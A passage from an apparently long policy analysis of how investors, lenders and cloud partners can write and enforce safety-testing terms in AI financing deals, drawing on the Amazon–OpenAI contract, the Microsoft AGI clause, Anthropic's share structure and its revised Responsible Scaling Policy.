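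Representations also go out of date, so the funder should have the developer repeat them before each payment. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for its later payments to OpenAI, requires OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief to certify at each share purchase that the required statements are still true. However, for purchases before OpenAI lists its shares, most of the statements only have to be true enough to avoid a material adverse effect, the standard in the Akorn case. A funder could ask for a stricter standard for the statements about safety testing, and could also ask for the head of testing to sign the certificate.

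The covenant to test before release should define "release" as any use of the model by people outside the test team. Otherwise, a developer could give the model to ten thousand customers as a "preview", or use it only inside the company, and claim that it had released nothing. The covenant should also set a minimum testing time and require a gap of perhaps ten business days between the report and the launch. Without these terms, the developer could give the evaluator three days with the model and obtain the report an hour before launch.

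How quickly a partner learns of an incident depends partly on when the notice period starts. OpenAI has to tell Amazon about certain events within two business days of OpenAI's senior management becoming aware of them, though the public version of the contract does not identify those events. If a safety clause used the same wording, staff could delay the notice by not telling senior managers. Starting the notice period when any employee records the incident would prevent this, but it may discourage employees from recording incidents. A developer might also send hundreds of trivial notices to hide a serious one, so each notice should state how severe the incident was.

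An audit right is worth little if the records no longer exist. A developer could delete test logs after 30 days under a general data policy, or route sensitive discussions through its lawyers and claim privilege. A contractual duty to keep the logs for several years would cost little compared with running the tests. FTC staff found that cloud partners may already have some information rights, but they would still need the developer to accept this duty if those rights do not cover old test records.

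Suspension is the fastest remedy and probably the hardest to use well. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $30 million a day on average. If Amazon could suspend service and still collect that money, it could use a safety clause to hurt a competitor. But Amazon would lose money by suspending service if payments stopped too. A cloud partner that stops reselling a model also loses its fees, which were about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

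The sample clause leaves the trigger to an evaluator for these reasons. A developer could still avoid the clause by moving customers to a slightly altered model under a new name, so it should cover any version with the same fault. A general right to cancel is no substitute for this clause. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic's agreements with xAI are largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, which is far too slow if a model is helping people break into computers.

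Anthropic warns that insurers could not cover a catastrophe. If so, requiring a developer to insure against one would be pointless. A funder can ask for smaller cover that is available, but a developer could meet that requirement with a policy that pays very little. Under a $500 million policy with a $450 million deductible, the insurer would pay at most $50 million. The funder should read the exclusions, limit the deductible and require notice of any change to the policy. It should also ask what the insurer wanted to know about the developer's safety testing before agreeing to provide cover.

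Lenders hesitate to declare a default because the consequences are so severe. A lender that demands $10 billion back over a missing report could bankrupt the developer and lose much of its own money, and the developer knows this. A smaller penalty, such as a higher interest rate, is a more believable threat. Lenders already offer loans whose interest rate changes with environmental or social targets, and an extra 0.25 per cent on a $10 billion loan would cost a developer $25 million a year. A developer could borrow through a separate company that never made the safety-testing promise, so the clause should cover every company in the group that builds or releases models.

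Limits on damages can weaken all of these terms. The contract between Amazon and OpenAI caps monetary claims under it at the part of the $35 billion still unpaid when the alleged breach occurs. Once Amazon has paid in full, the cap for later breaches is zero, except for intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. Other agreements between the two companies may provide separate remedies. A funder should check that the cap in its own contract does not fall to zero once it has paid the developer in full.

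### The clause on artificial general intelligence

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that some of its rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI was judged to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The table draws on Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and OpenAI's (2025) announcement of the October 2025 terms.

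| Date | What depended on AGI | How the companies would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft would sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" | The announcement gave no test |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft's commercial rights | Whether OpenAI had systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profits |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, until 2030 at the latest, its access to research methods | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
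| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Fixed dates: the licence runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 |

The charter's definition would be very hard to apply in court. A judge would have to list the kinds of economically valuable work, value each, and compare people with machines at all of them. The reported profit test replaced most of this with accounting, though whether a system is able to earn $100 billion is still partly a forecast. It also measured how much a system could earn rather than how capable it was, so a mediocre model with a billion customers might pass. Safety terms can also measure the wrong thing. "No regulator has fined the Developer" is easy to check, but a developer could meet it for years without testing anything.

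The choice of judge was a separate problem, because Microsoft's rights would shrink if AGI arrived. That gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it and Microsoft a reason to object. The panel made a one-sided declaration less of a threat, but OpenAI did not announce who would choose the panel's members or what evidence they would see, and the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. In a safety contract, the party with bad news may avoid starting the process, so either side should be able to call in the evaluator.

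On 27 February 2026 the two companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect. His history records no verdict by the panel, so the companies appear to have dropped the question before the panel had to rule on it. Hart and Moore's model predicts this, because two parties will replace an old contract when both gain from a new one.

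Safety terms in a contract have a serious weakness, because the funder and the developer can drop them whenever both find them inconvenient, and the people an unsafe model might harm have no say. Amazon's contract with OpenAI, for example, lets the two companies waive any term in writing and bars outsiders from enforcing the contract. Funders who want a safety term to last could make any waiver subject to the consent of a third party, such as the other investors in the round, or require the developer to publish every waiver.

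Other parts of the October 2025 agreement would be easier for a court to check. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". That condition does concern safety, but unless the full contract defines "appropriate", it is too vague to check, just like "the model is safe".

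### Conditions in the largest financings

Large funders attach conditions to their money. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) calls the conditions milestones, but neither article lists them. By late October, Google had $20 billion left to invest under the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, so Anthropic had probably met some of them.

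Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic that month. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon paid $5 billion at once and tied up to $20 billion more to commercial milestones. According to Mint, the remaining $15 billion is split into three instalments of $5 billion, which depend on Anthropic reaching agreed levels of computing capacity. Computing capacity works well in a contract because both companies can measure it. But it has no direct connection with safety, and a developer that hurries to add capacity may have less time for testing.

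More is public about Amazon's investment in OpenAI, because Amazon filed the contract with the SEC. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes $15 billion due in March 2026 and another $35 billion due once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares, whichever came first. Just before the companies signed, Shopifreaks' *Amazon ties $50 billion OpenAI investment to IPO and AGI goals* (2026) reported that they were negotiating to link most of the money to a listing or to AGI. Whether the final contract includes an AGI condition is unclear, because Amazon removed the definition of the event that would oblige it to pay from the published version.

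The conditions still visible in the contract are ordinary. OpenAI's statements must be true, it must have kept its promises, regulators must have approved, and the company must not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon also redacted the conditions about commercial agreements and unnamed "Specified Events". SEC rules let a company leave out details that it treats as private and considers immaterial. If one of the redacted conditions concerns safety testing, Amazon considered it immaterial to its shareholders.

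Lenders' terms are even less visible. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Contracts for bonds of that grade commonly restrict further borrowing and asset sales. Forkast also describes $71 billion of debt raised through separate companies that buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with the senior notes backed by Broadcom's credit. Holders of those notes have little reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models, because they expect Broadcom to pay if Anthropic does not. A testing promise from the company that owns the chips would not bind Anthropic unless the lease included it too.

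None of the conditions made public in these deals mentions safety testing, and the disclosed milestones concern computing, commerce and a stock-market listing. The redacted passages and unpublished loan terms could contain a safety-testing requirement, but there is little sign that large funders have made testing a condition of payment.

### Three billion dollars now and seven billion on a report

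Suppose an investor agrees to buy $10 billion of a developer's shares at a fixed price. It pays $3 billion at signing and will pay $7 billion when an evaluator gives the developer's next model a favourable report. Raising the $7 billion elsewhere would cost the developer $700 million more, so a favourable report is worth that much to it. These numbers are invented.

A strict evaluator would pass the developer's present testing 60 per cent of the time. Better testing would cost $50 million and raise that to 85 per cent. The developer's expected gain from the improvement is:

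(0.85 − 0.60) × $700 million = $175 million

This is well above the cost, so the developer improves its testing. Under the same $7 billion condition, a lenient evaluator would pass the present testing 95 per cent of the time and the better testing 98 per cent. The improvement would then be worth only $21 million, and the developer would not pay for it.

The developer would prefer the lenient evaluator, with which it can expect $665 million (0.95 × 700). With the strict one, it can expect $545 million after paying $50 million for better tests (0.85 × 700 − 50). Being allowed to choose the evaluator is therefore worth $120 million to the developer, many times any likely evaluation fee.

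Letting the investor choose whether to waive the condition doesn't solve the problem, because its interest changes with the share price. If the shares rose by half before the report arrived, the $7 billion would buy shares worth $10.5 billion. An unfavourable report would then cost the investor a $3.5 billion profit, and could also reduce the value of the shares it bought at signing. It would want to waive the condition unless the defect was bad enough to cut the shares' value by more than a third. If the shares instead fell by 30 per cent, the investor would be due to pay $7 billion for shares worth $4.9 billion, and might welcome an unfavourable report as a way out of the purchase.

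Recent price rises have been much larger than that. Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and by November the company was worth about $2 trillion. An investor with the right to buy more shares at April's price would still have bought them after a bad test report, unless it expected their value to fall by more than 80 per cent.

Amazon's contract with OpenAI let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time, without waiting for a milestone. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid the whole $35 billion by early August 2026, although OpenAI had not listed its shares. Amazon's filing did not identify any milestone that OpenAI had met, and Amazon may have chosen to buy early, so the payment does not prove that OpenAI met one. If a safety report had been among the conditions, Amazon could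 have used its right to buy early to pay without it.

When they sign the contract, the investor and the developer can arrange for the evaluator to be independent of them both, before either knows how the share price will move. They could agree on a list of evaluators and choose one at random when the model is ready, as in the Gujarat trial. They could also pay the fee upfront to a third party, who would pass it to the evaluator regardless of the findings. Both sides should receive the report at the same time.

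They also have to decide what the report must contain. If delivery alone releases the money, the developer gets the $7 billion even if the report is damning. If the evaluator must declare the model acceptable, the $7 billion depends on one person's opinion, and both sides will press for the answer they want. It is safer to have the evaluator answer factual questions, such as whether it tested the version due for release, whether it saw the discarded runs, and whether any result crossed a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework. The contract should attach the framework as it stood at signing, since the developer can rewrite it later.

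A bad report could lower the price instead of cancelling the payment. With a 5 per cent discount on the $7 billion, only $350 million would depend on the report, so there would be less pressure on the evaluator and less reason to waive the condition. The contract should also identify the model by the amount of computing used to train it. If the contract refers only to the "next model", the developer could release a small, harmless one, collect the money and launch the powerful one a month later.

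### Whether funders can demand any of this

Investors competing for shares in a popular developer may have no power to ask for such terms. Anthropic's September 2025 funding round grew from a planned $5 billion to $13 billion, and the company named at least 19 participants (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). By mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, according to thezvi, and still held most of it. A company with that much money can turn away an investor who wants to delay its next launch.

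The objection is correct for most investors in such a round, but it does not explain the behaviour of the largest funders. Google and Amazon obtained conditions on the tens of billions of dollars they committed to the same sought-after company, and the conditions made public are commercial. They could probably have asked for an evaluator's report as well. But a delayed launch would cost them resale fees, and 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

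Computing suppliers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA. It also said that about 80 per cent of its planned $518 billion of infrastructure spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A supplier that signs a ten-year contract without a testing clause has little leverage over the developer until it negotiates the next expansion.

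An investor can also pay the developer to accept a covenant to test. If the covenant would cost the developer $40 million in delays and staff time, an investor putting in $10 billion could offset that by paying 0.4 per cent more for its shares. But every shareholder benefits from better testing, so an investor that owns 2 per cent of the company would bear the whole $40 million and receive about 2 per cent of the gain in the company's value. It makes more sense for the lead investor, which usually negotiates the main terms of a private round, to request the covenant on behalf of all the investors and spread the cost among them.

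Smaller investors can ask for terms that cost the developer almost nothing. For example, they can request a copy of any safety report the developer gives another funder, and a copy, with dangerous details removed, of each incident report it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Private investors should also check how long their rights last, because their special rights to information usually end when a company lists its shares. After that, they receive the same public filings as everyone else. Lenders and cloud partners keep their contractual rights until the contracts end, so a covenant to test is more likely to remain in force after a listing if it is in a loan or a ten-year computing agreement than if it is in a shareholders' agreement.

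## What founders' and investors' own shares reveal

After a developer goes public, most investors lose their private rights to information, but securities law still lets them see how many shares the founders and directors keep. A founder who knows of a serious defect has a reason to sell, so it looks reassuring when founders keep a large stake.

### Why keeping shares can be informative

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, modelled an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a project and knows what it is worth, while investors do not. Investors cannot rely on what the entrepreneur says, but they can observe what share of the project the entrepreneur keeps. Keeping a large share is risky because it ties up the owner's wealth in one company. The owner of a good project will accept more of that risk to avoid selling shares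 for less than they are worth, whereas the owner of a bad project would be accepting it to hold shares they knew were overpriced.

Let *α* be the share the entrepreneur keeps, and *μ*(*α*) the value that investors infer from it. *μ*′(*α*) is the rate at which that value rises as the share grows. The entrepreneur's dislike of risk is *b*, and *Z* is the part of the project's risk that is unrelated to the wider market. When investors' inferences are correct, the entrepreneur's best choice satisfies:

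(1 − *α*) × *μ*′(*α*) = *b* × *Z* × *α*

The left side is the benefit of keeping slightly more, because investors then pay a higher price for the fraction sold, 1 − *α*. The right side is the cost of the extra risk. Solving the equation gives the value that investors should infer from each stake:

*μ*(*α*) = *μ*₀ − *bZ* × [ln(1 − *α*) + *α*]

Here *μ*₀ is the value at which the project just covers its costs. The table uses invented figures, sets *μ*₀ and *bZ* to 100, and assumes that all the risk is specific to the project.

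| Share the owner keeps | Value investors infer | Cost of the risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 102.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 119.3 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 180.9 | 32.0 |

Neither the owner of the project worth 102.3 nor the owner of the one worth 119.3 gains by imitating the other. If the owner of the worse project kept 50 per cent to make it look like the better one, they would sell the other half for 8.5 more than it is worth but take on 10.5 of extra risk, ending up 2 worse off. If the owner of the better project kept only 20 per cent, they would save 10.5 on risk but sell the other 80 per cent for 13.6 too little, ending up 3.1 worse off.

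An owner who signals a project's value by keeping shares takes on risk. In this example, an owner who could prove that value would sell the whole project to avoid the risk. Leland and Pyle also show that, for a project of given quality, an owner keeps less if the project is riskier or if they are more averse to risk. A funder therefore can't rank developers by the percentage their founders hold.

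### The rule that securitisers keep 5 per cent

US law requires securitisers, firms that bundle loans and sell claims on the repayments, to keep a stake in what they sell. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they could pass on the risk of bad mortgages to investors who knew little about the borrowers. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered regulators to make securitisers keep at least 5 per cent of the credit risk. The rule took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans a year later. A firm can keep 5 per cent of every class of security in a deal, or a slice worth 5 per cent that absorbs the first losses.

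Some evidence links stakes of this kind to better loans. Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam (2017), in *Design of Financial Securities*, studied US mortgage deals from before the crisis, when issuers chose the size of the first-loss slice. Deals with a larger slice had fewer defaults than the visible features of their loans would predict. Craig Furfine (2020), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, looked at commercial property loans after the rule took effect. Lenders lent less against each property's value and required more income to cover the payments, but they also charged higher interest. Other changes in the market at the time may explain part of this. The rule exempts home loans that meet certain standards, and a federal appeals court in 2018 freed many managers of corporate-loan pools from it.

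A compulsory 5 per cent stake cannot be the signal that Leland and Pyle describe, because careful and careless firms must keep the same minimum. It can only change how firms behave after the rule applies to them. A large voluntary stake does not prove that its owner is right either. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had kept tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-linked securities when the market collapsed, largely because they thought those securities were safe.

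A firm's first-loss slice mainly loses value when loans are bad, whereas a founder's shares in a developer also gain value when a launch goes well.

### A founder deciding whether to skip a test

Suppose a founder holds 2 per cent of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, or $30 billion. Skipping a safety test would add a 1 per cent chance that an accident destroys the company, and would bring a release forward, which adds 2 per cent to the company's value. These are invented figures. For the founder, the expected results are:

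Loss: 1% × $30 billion = $300 million

Gain: 2% × $30 billion = $600 million

A founder who cares only about expected wealth skips the test. A founder with 4 per cent of the company would still skip it, because the expected loss would be $600 million and the gain $1.2 billion. The net gain from skipping is *s* × *V* × (*g* − *q*), where *s* is the founder's share, *V* the company's value, *g* the proportional gain from an earlier release and *q* the added chance of ruin. The share changes the size of the net gain but not whether it is positive. If the early release were worth only 0.5 per cent of the company's value, the founder would run the test with any stake, so the pressure to launch matters more than the size of the stake.

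A founder who fears personal ruin might choose differently. Suppose the founder has $1 billion in other assets and values each doubling of wealth equally (logarithmic utility). On the same odds, this founder would run the test with $30 billion in shares but would narrowly decide to skip it with $3 billion. A large stake can thus encourage caution if it makes up nearly all of the founder's wealth, but funders seldom know what else a founder owns.

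How long a founder must hold the shares also matters. If only a third of the accident risk fell within a one-year ban on selling, a founder who planned to sell straight afterwards would expect to lose $100 million instead of $300 million, while the gain would still be $600 million. A longer ban, unlike a bigger stake, would make the founder bear more of the risk.

These calculations all exclude harm to outsiders, because limited liability means the founder would not have to pay for it. A retained stake is therefore evidence that a founder believes in the company's value, but it is little evidence of sound testing and no evidence of concern for people outside the company.

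A founder's lack of shares can also be misleading. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. Taken literally, Leland and Pyle's logic would suggest that he had no confidence in the company, but few people would have concluded that.

### What Anthropic's insiders sold and kept

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, that came to about $280 million each, or nearly $2 billion in total. Each founder sold only about 1.4 per cent of their holding. Dario Amodei's stake in the Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent, almost entirely because new shares were issued to other people.

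Amodei's percentage stake also depends on which shares are counted in the company's total. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put his stake at about 2 per cent. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion with every potential share included. On that basis, his remaining 237 million shares and options, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, are about 1.3 per cent of the company.

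The founders gave a strong sign of confidence by the standard of Leland and Pyle's model. But they can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Banks normally ask for this restriction, called a lock-up, to protect the share price. Until it ends in November 2027, investors can't learn anything about tests the company has run since the listing from the founders still holding their shares. The founders' personal exposure is also smaller than it looks, because they have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

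Other insiders had more freedom to sell. Financial Express listed the finance chief, Krishna Rao, among those who sold nothing in the offering. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that eight days after trading began, he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them for $90 to $92. The sale brought in about $75 million and covered roughly 5 per cent of the shares and options listed on the form. A person whose wealth is mostly in one company has ordinary reasons to sell that much, so the sale is weak evidence about the company.

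Sales by employees will reveal even less. Mint reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before a plan takes effect. This makes it harder for an employee who has just seen a bad test result to sell before the public learns of it, so investors cannot infer a recent failure from a wave of sales.

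Director Christopher Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares, and a charitable fund set up by fellow director Reed Hastings expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Liddell is one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The other, Vas Narasimhan, had 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the offer price. Both directors who would discuss a failed test therefore own shares that could fall in value if the public heard about it.

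### Who controls Anthropic

Votes at Anthropic are largely separate from money. In its S-1, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and employees | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it; generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
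| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of ordinary votes, including elections of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it, since each has one vote on the matter. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through Class A shares, which brings their combined vote to roughly 61 per cent. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal for an outside audit of Anthropic's safety testing even if every other shareholder supported it.

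The founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes does not shrink when they sell shares or the company issues new ones. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report, notes that Anthropic warned investors about this separation of votes from economic stakes. A founder could therefore sell nearly all their shares after the lock-up and keep the same say over the company. Anyone who treats the founders' shareholdings as a check on their decisions should watch for such sales.

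The case for the structure is that it protects Anthropic's mission, which its charter defines as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. If its testers found a problem that would take three months to fix just as a rival was about to launch, ordinary shareholders might want to replace directors who approved the delay, but they could not. At the ceremony that opened trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The share structure makes it easier for him to keep that promise.

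It also leaves shareholders little recourse if he breaks it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warned its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders sometimes raise safety problems that a founder would rather ignore. In August 2026 Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholder activists on that subject for years. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with those of Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times.

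The Trust is meant to guard against founders who stray from the company's mission. Anthropic intends it to have independent trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They would not profit from an early launch, so they lack a founder's financial incentive to skip a test. But they also would not lose money in an accident, so funders have to rely on their sense of duty and their knowledge.

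The Trust can replace directors but can't itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. When loops described the board in early October, the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats but had left one empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz concludes in thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

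The Trust's control over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but Anthropic has used the exemption to give management a bigger role in choosing directors.

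How the founders and trustees behave will determine which of the two readings is right, and so far they have little public record of using these powers. A funder could get better evidence than the share classes provide by asking whether the trustees see safety test results before a release, whether they can speak to the testers without management present, and whether the Trust has ever refused to reappoint a director.

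### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has both control of OpenAI and a financial stake in it. Under the restructuring OpenAI announced in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales have probably reduced those percentages. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

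The Foundation therefore benefits from higher share prices, while Anthropic's Trust does not. On the invented odds above, skipping the test would be worth about $3.9 billion to the Foundation through its 26 per cent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Its directors might find that money hard to refuse because the Foundation could spend it on medical research or other good causes.

As a safeguard, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance the two. OpenAI's written rule is stricter, but an outsider would struggle to prove what a director had considered. When OpenAI restructured, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company it supervises, so the directors were largely overseeing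 themselves.

### Investors who put in their own money

Leland and Pyle extend their argument to investors who gather information about a company. An adviser who sells a report has trouble proving that it is good, and buyers may pass it on to people who haven't paid. An investor who buys shares after doing the research avoids both problems, because the shares provide a return on the research and the purchase shows that the investor believes it. By this reasoning, a small pension fund could save the cost of a technical review by following a larger investor that had done one.

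Brad Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, was an early investor in Anthropic and asked to buy another $5 billion of shares in the offering, according to WGCU. He also called the offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. The request is better evidence of his opinion than the praise, since he would lose money if he were wrong. But both reflect his view of the company's value, and he could have made the request without reading any safety test logs.

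The signal is weaker still when an investor also sells to the developer. Suppose a cloud partner pays $10 billion for shares, and the developer spends it all on the partner's computing, on which the partner makes a $3 billion profit. The partner would break even if the shares fell to $7 billion, while a pension fund that bought at the same price would lose 30 per cent. Several of the chip suppliers and cloud companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately alongside the offering are in a similar position.

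### When a cloud partner finds a problem

Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion for computing and plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, in both cases "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

Both companies also record accounting profits when Anthropic's value goes up. When a private developer raises money at a higher share price, existing shareholders can generally record the increase in the value of their stakes as a gain, although they have received no cash. A cloud partner that invests in the new round can help set the price that increases its own reported profit. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a multibillion-dollar gain of this kind in Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune estimate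 that such gains made up roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit growth. Neither is a primary source, so a funder should check the amounts in Amazon's and Alphabet's own filings.

Cloud partners are better placed than most funders to notice a problem, but reporting one could cost them a great deal. Suppose a cloud partner has a $100 billion stake, and the developer still owes it $100 billion for computing. The partner discovers a serious flaw in the developer's testing. If it tells the public, the shares fall by 10 per cent and it loses $10 billion. If it stays silent, there is some chance, *p*, of an accident that destroys the developer and costs the partner both the stake and the payments:

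$10 billion = *p* × $200 billion, so *p* = 5%

If the chance of an accident is below 5 per cent, the partner can expect to lose less money by staying silent. In practice, it could recover some of the lost payments by renting the computers to other customers after an accident. If it would lose only $20 billion of the payments, the threshold rises to about 8 per cent. A lender owed the same $100 billion but owning no shares would not lose $10 billion by speaking up, so even a small chance of an accident would give it a reason to do so.

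No other funder has more to lose than a cloud partner with $200 billion at risk. The partner should want the flaw fixed, and it has engineers who can help. An accident could also harm its customers and bring lawsuits against it. But it can protect itself by warning the developer privately. Although that may well lead to a repair, other funders would still not learn that the flaw had existed, or that the developer's own testers had missed it.

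If the developer ignores the warning, the partner has few ways to force a change. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly have no ordinary vote, so they would have to use their contracts or sell their shares. Some could sell soon. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the prospectus exempted the Class N shares in the private sale from the lock-up, although securities law still restricts their resale. A large sale by Amazon or Google would alarm other investors and lower the price of the seller's remaining shares, which gives both companies another reason to stay quiet.

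Other funders therefore shouldn't treat a cloud partner's silence or continued investment as evidence that the testing is sound. They can ask the partner whether it tested the latest model before launch and whether it has raised any safety concern in the past year. The partner may decline to answer. If it does reply, an answer from the engineers who did the testing is better evidence than one from the team that manages the investment.

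## Checking again after the money is committed

A funder's check of a developer's safety testing covers a single date, but a computing contract can run for ten years. Anthropic published system cards for at least three new models between late May and early September 2026. Developers also change models that are already on sale. None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied let outsiders confirm that customers were using the version the developer had tested. The people who ran the tests may leave, and the developer can rewrite the safety framework that the funder read.

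Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that one of these changes makes an important finding out of date. The finding then has a 53 per cent chance of still holding after six months (0.9⁶) and a 28 per cent chance after a year (0.9¹²).

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed substantially after investors had bought their shares. The first version, from September 2023, required specific safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed that pledge from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Investors had put $13 billion into the company five months earlier,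 while the old policy was in force.

Williams and Freund list several other changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had committed to protecting future models against theft by governments, but now only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher, and a promise to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from such models to an acceptable level. In return, it promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards and said it would make a significant effort to match any competitor's better ones if the cost was similar.

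Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

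Another reason, which Williams and Freund mention, is that a developer has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it brings expensive safeguards or a pause. Funders should consider this when reading any framework.

The two researchers worry that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would do the same. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Even so, the researchers came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

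Since version 2, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. An investor who skipped the footnotes would have thought the old pledge was stronger than it was.

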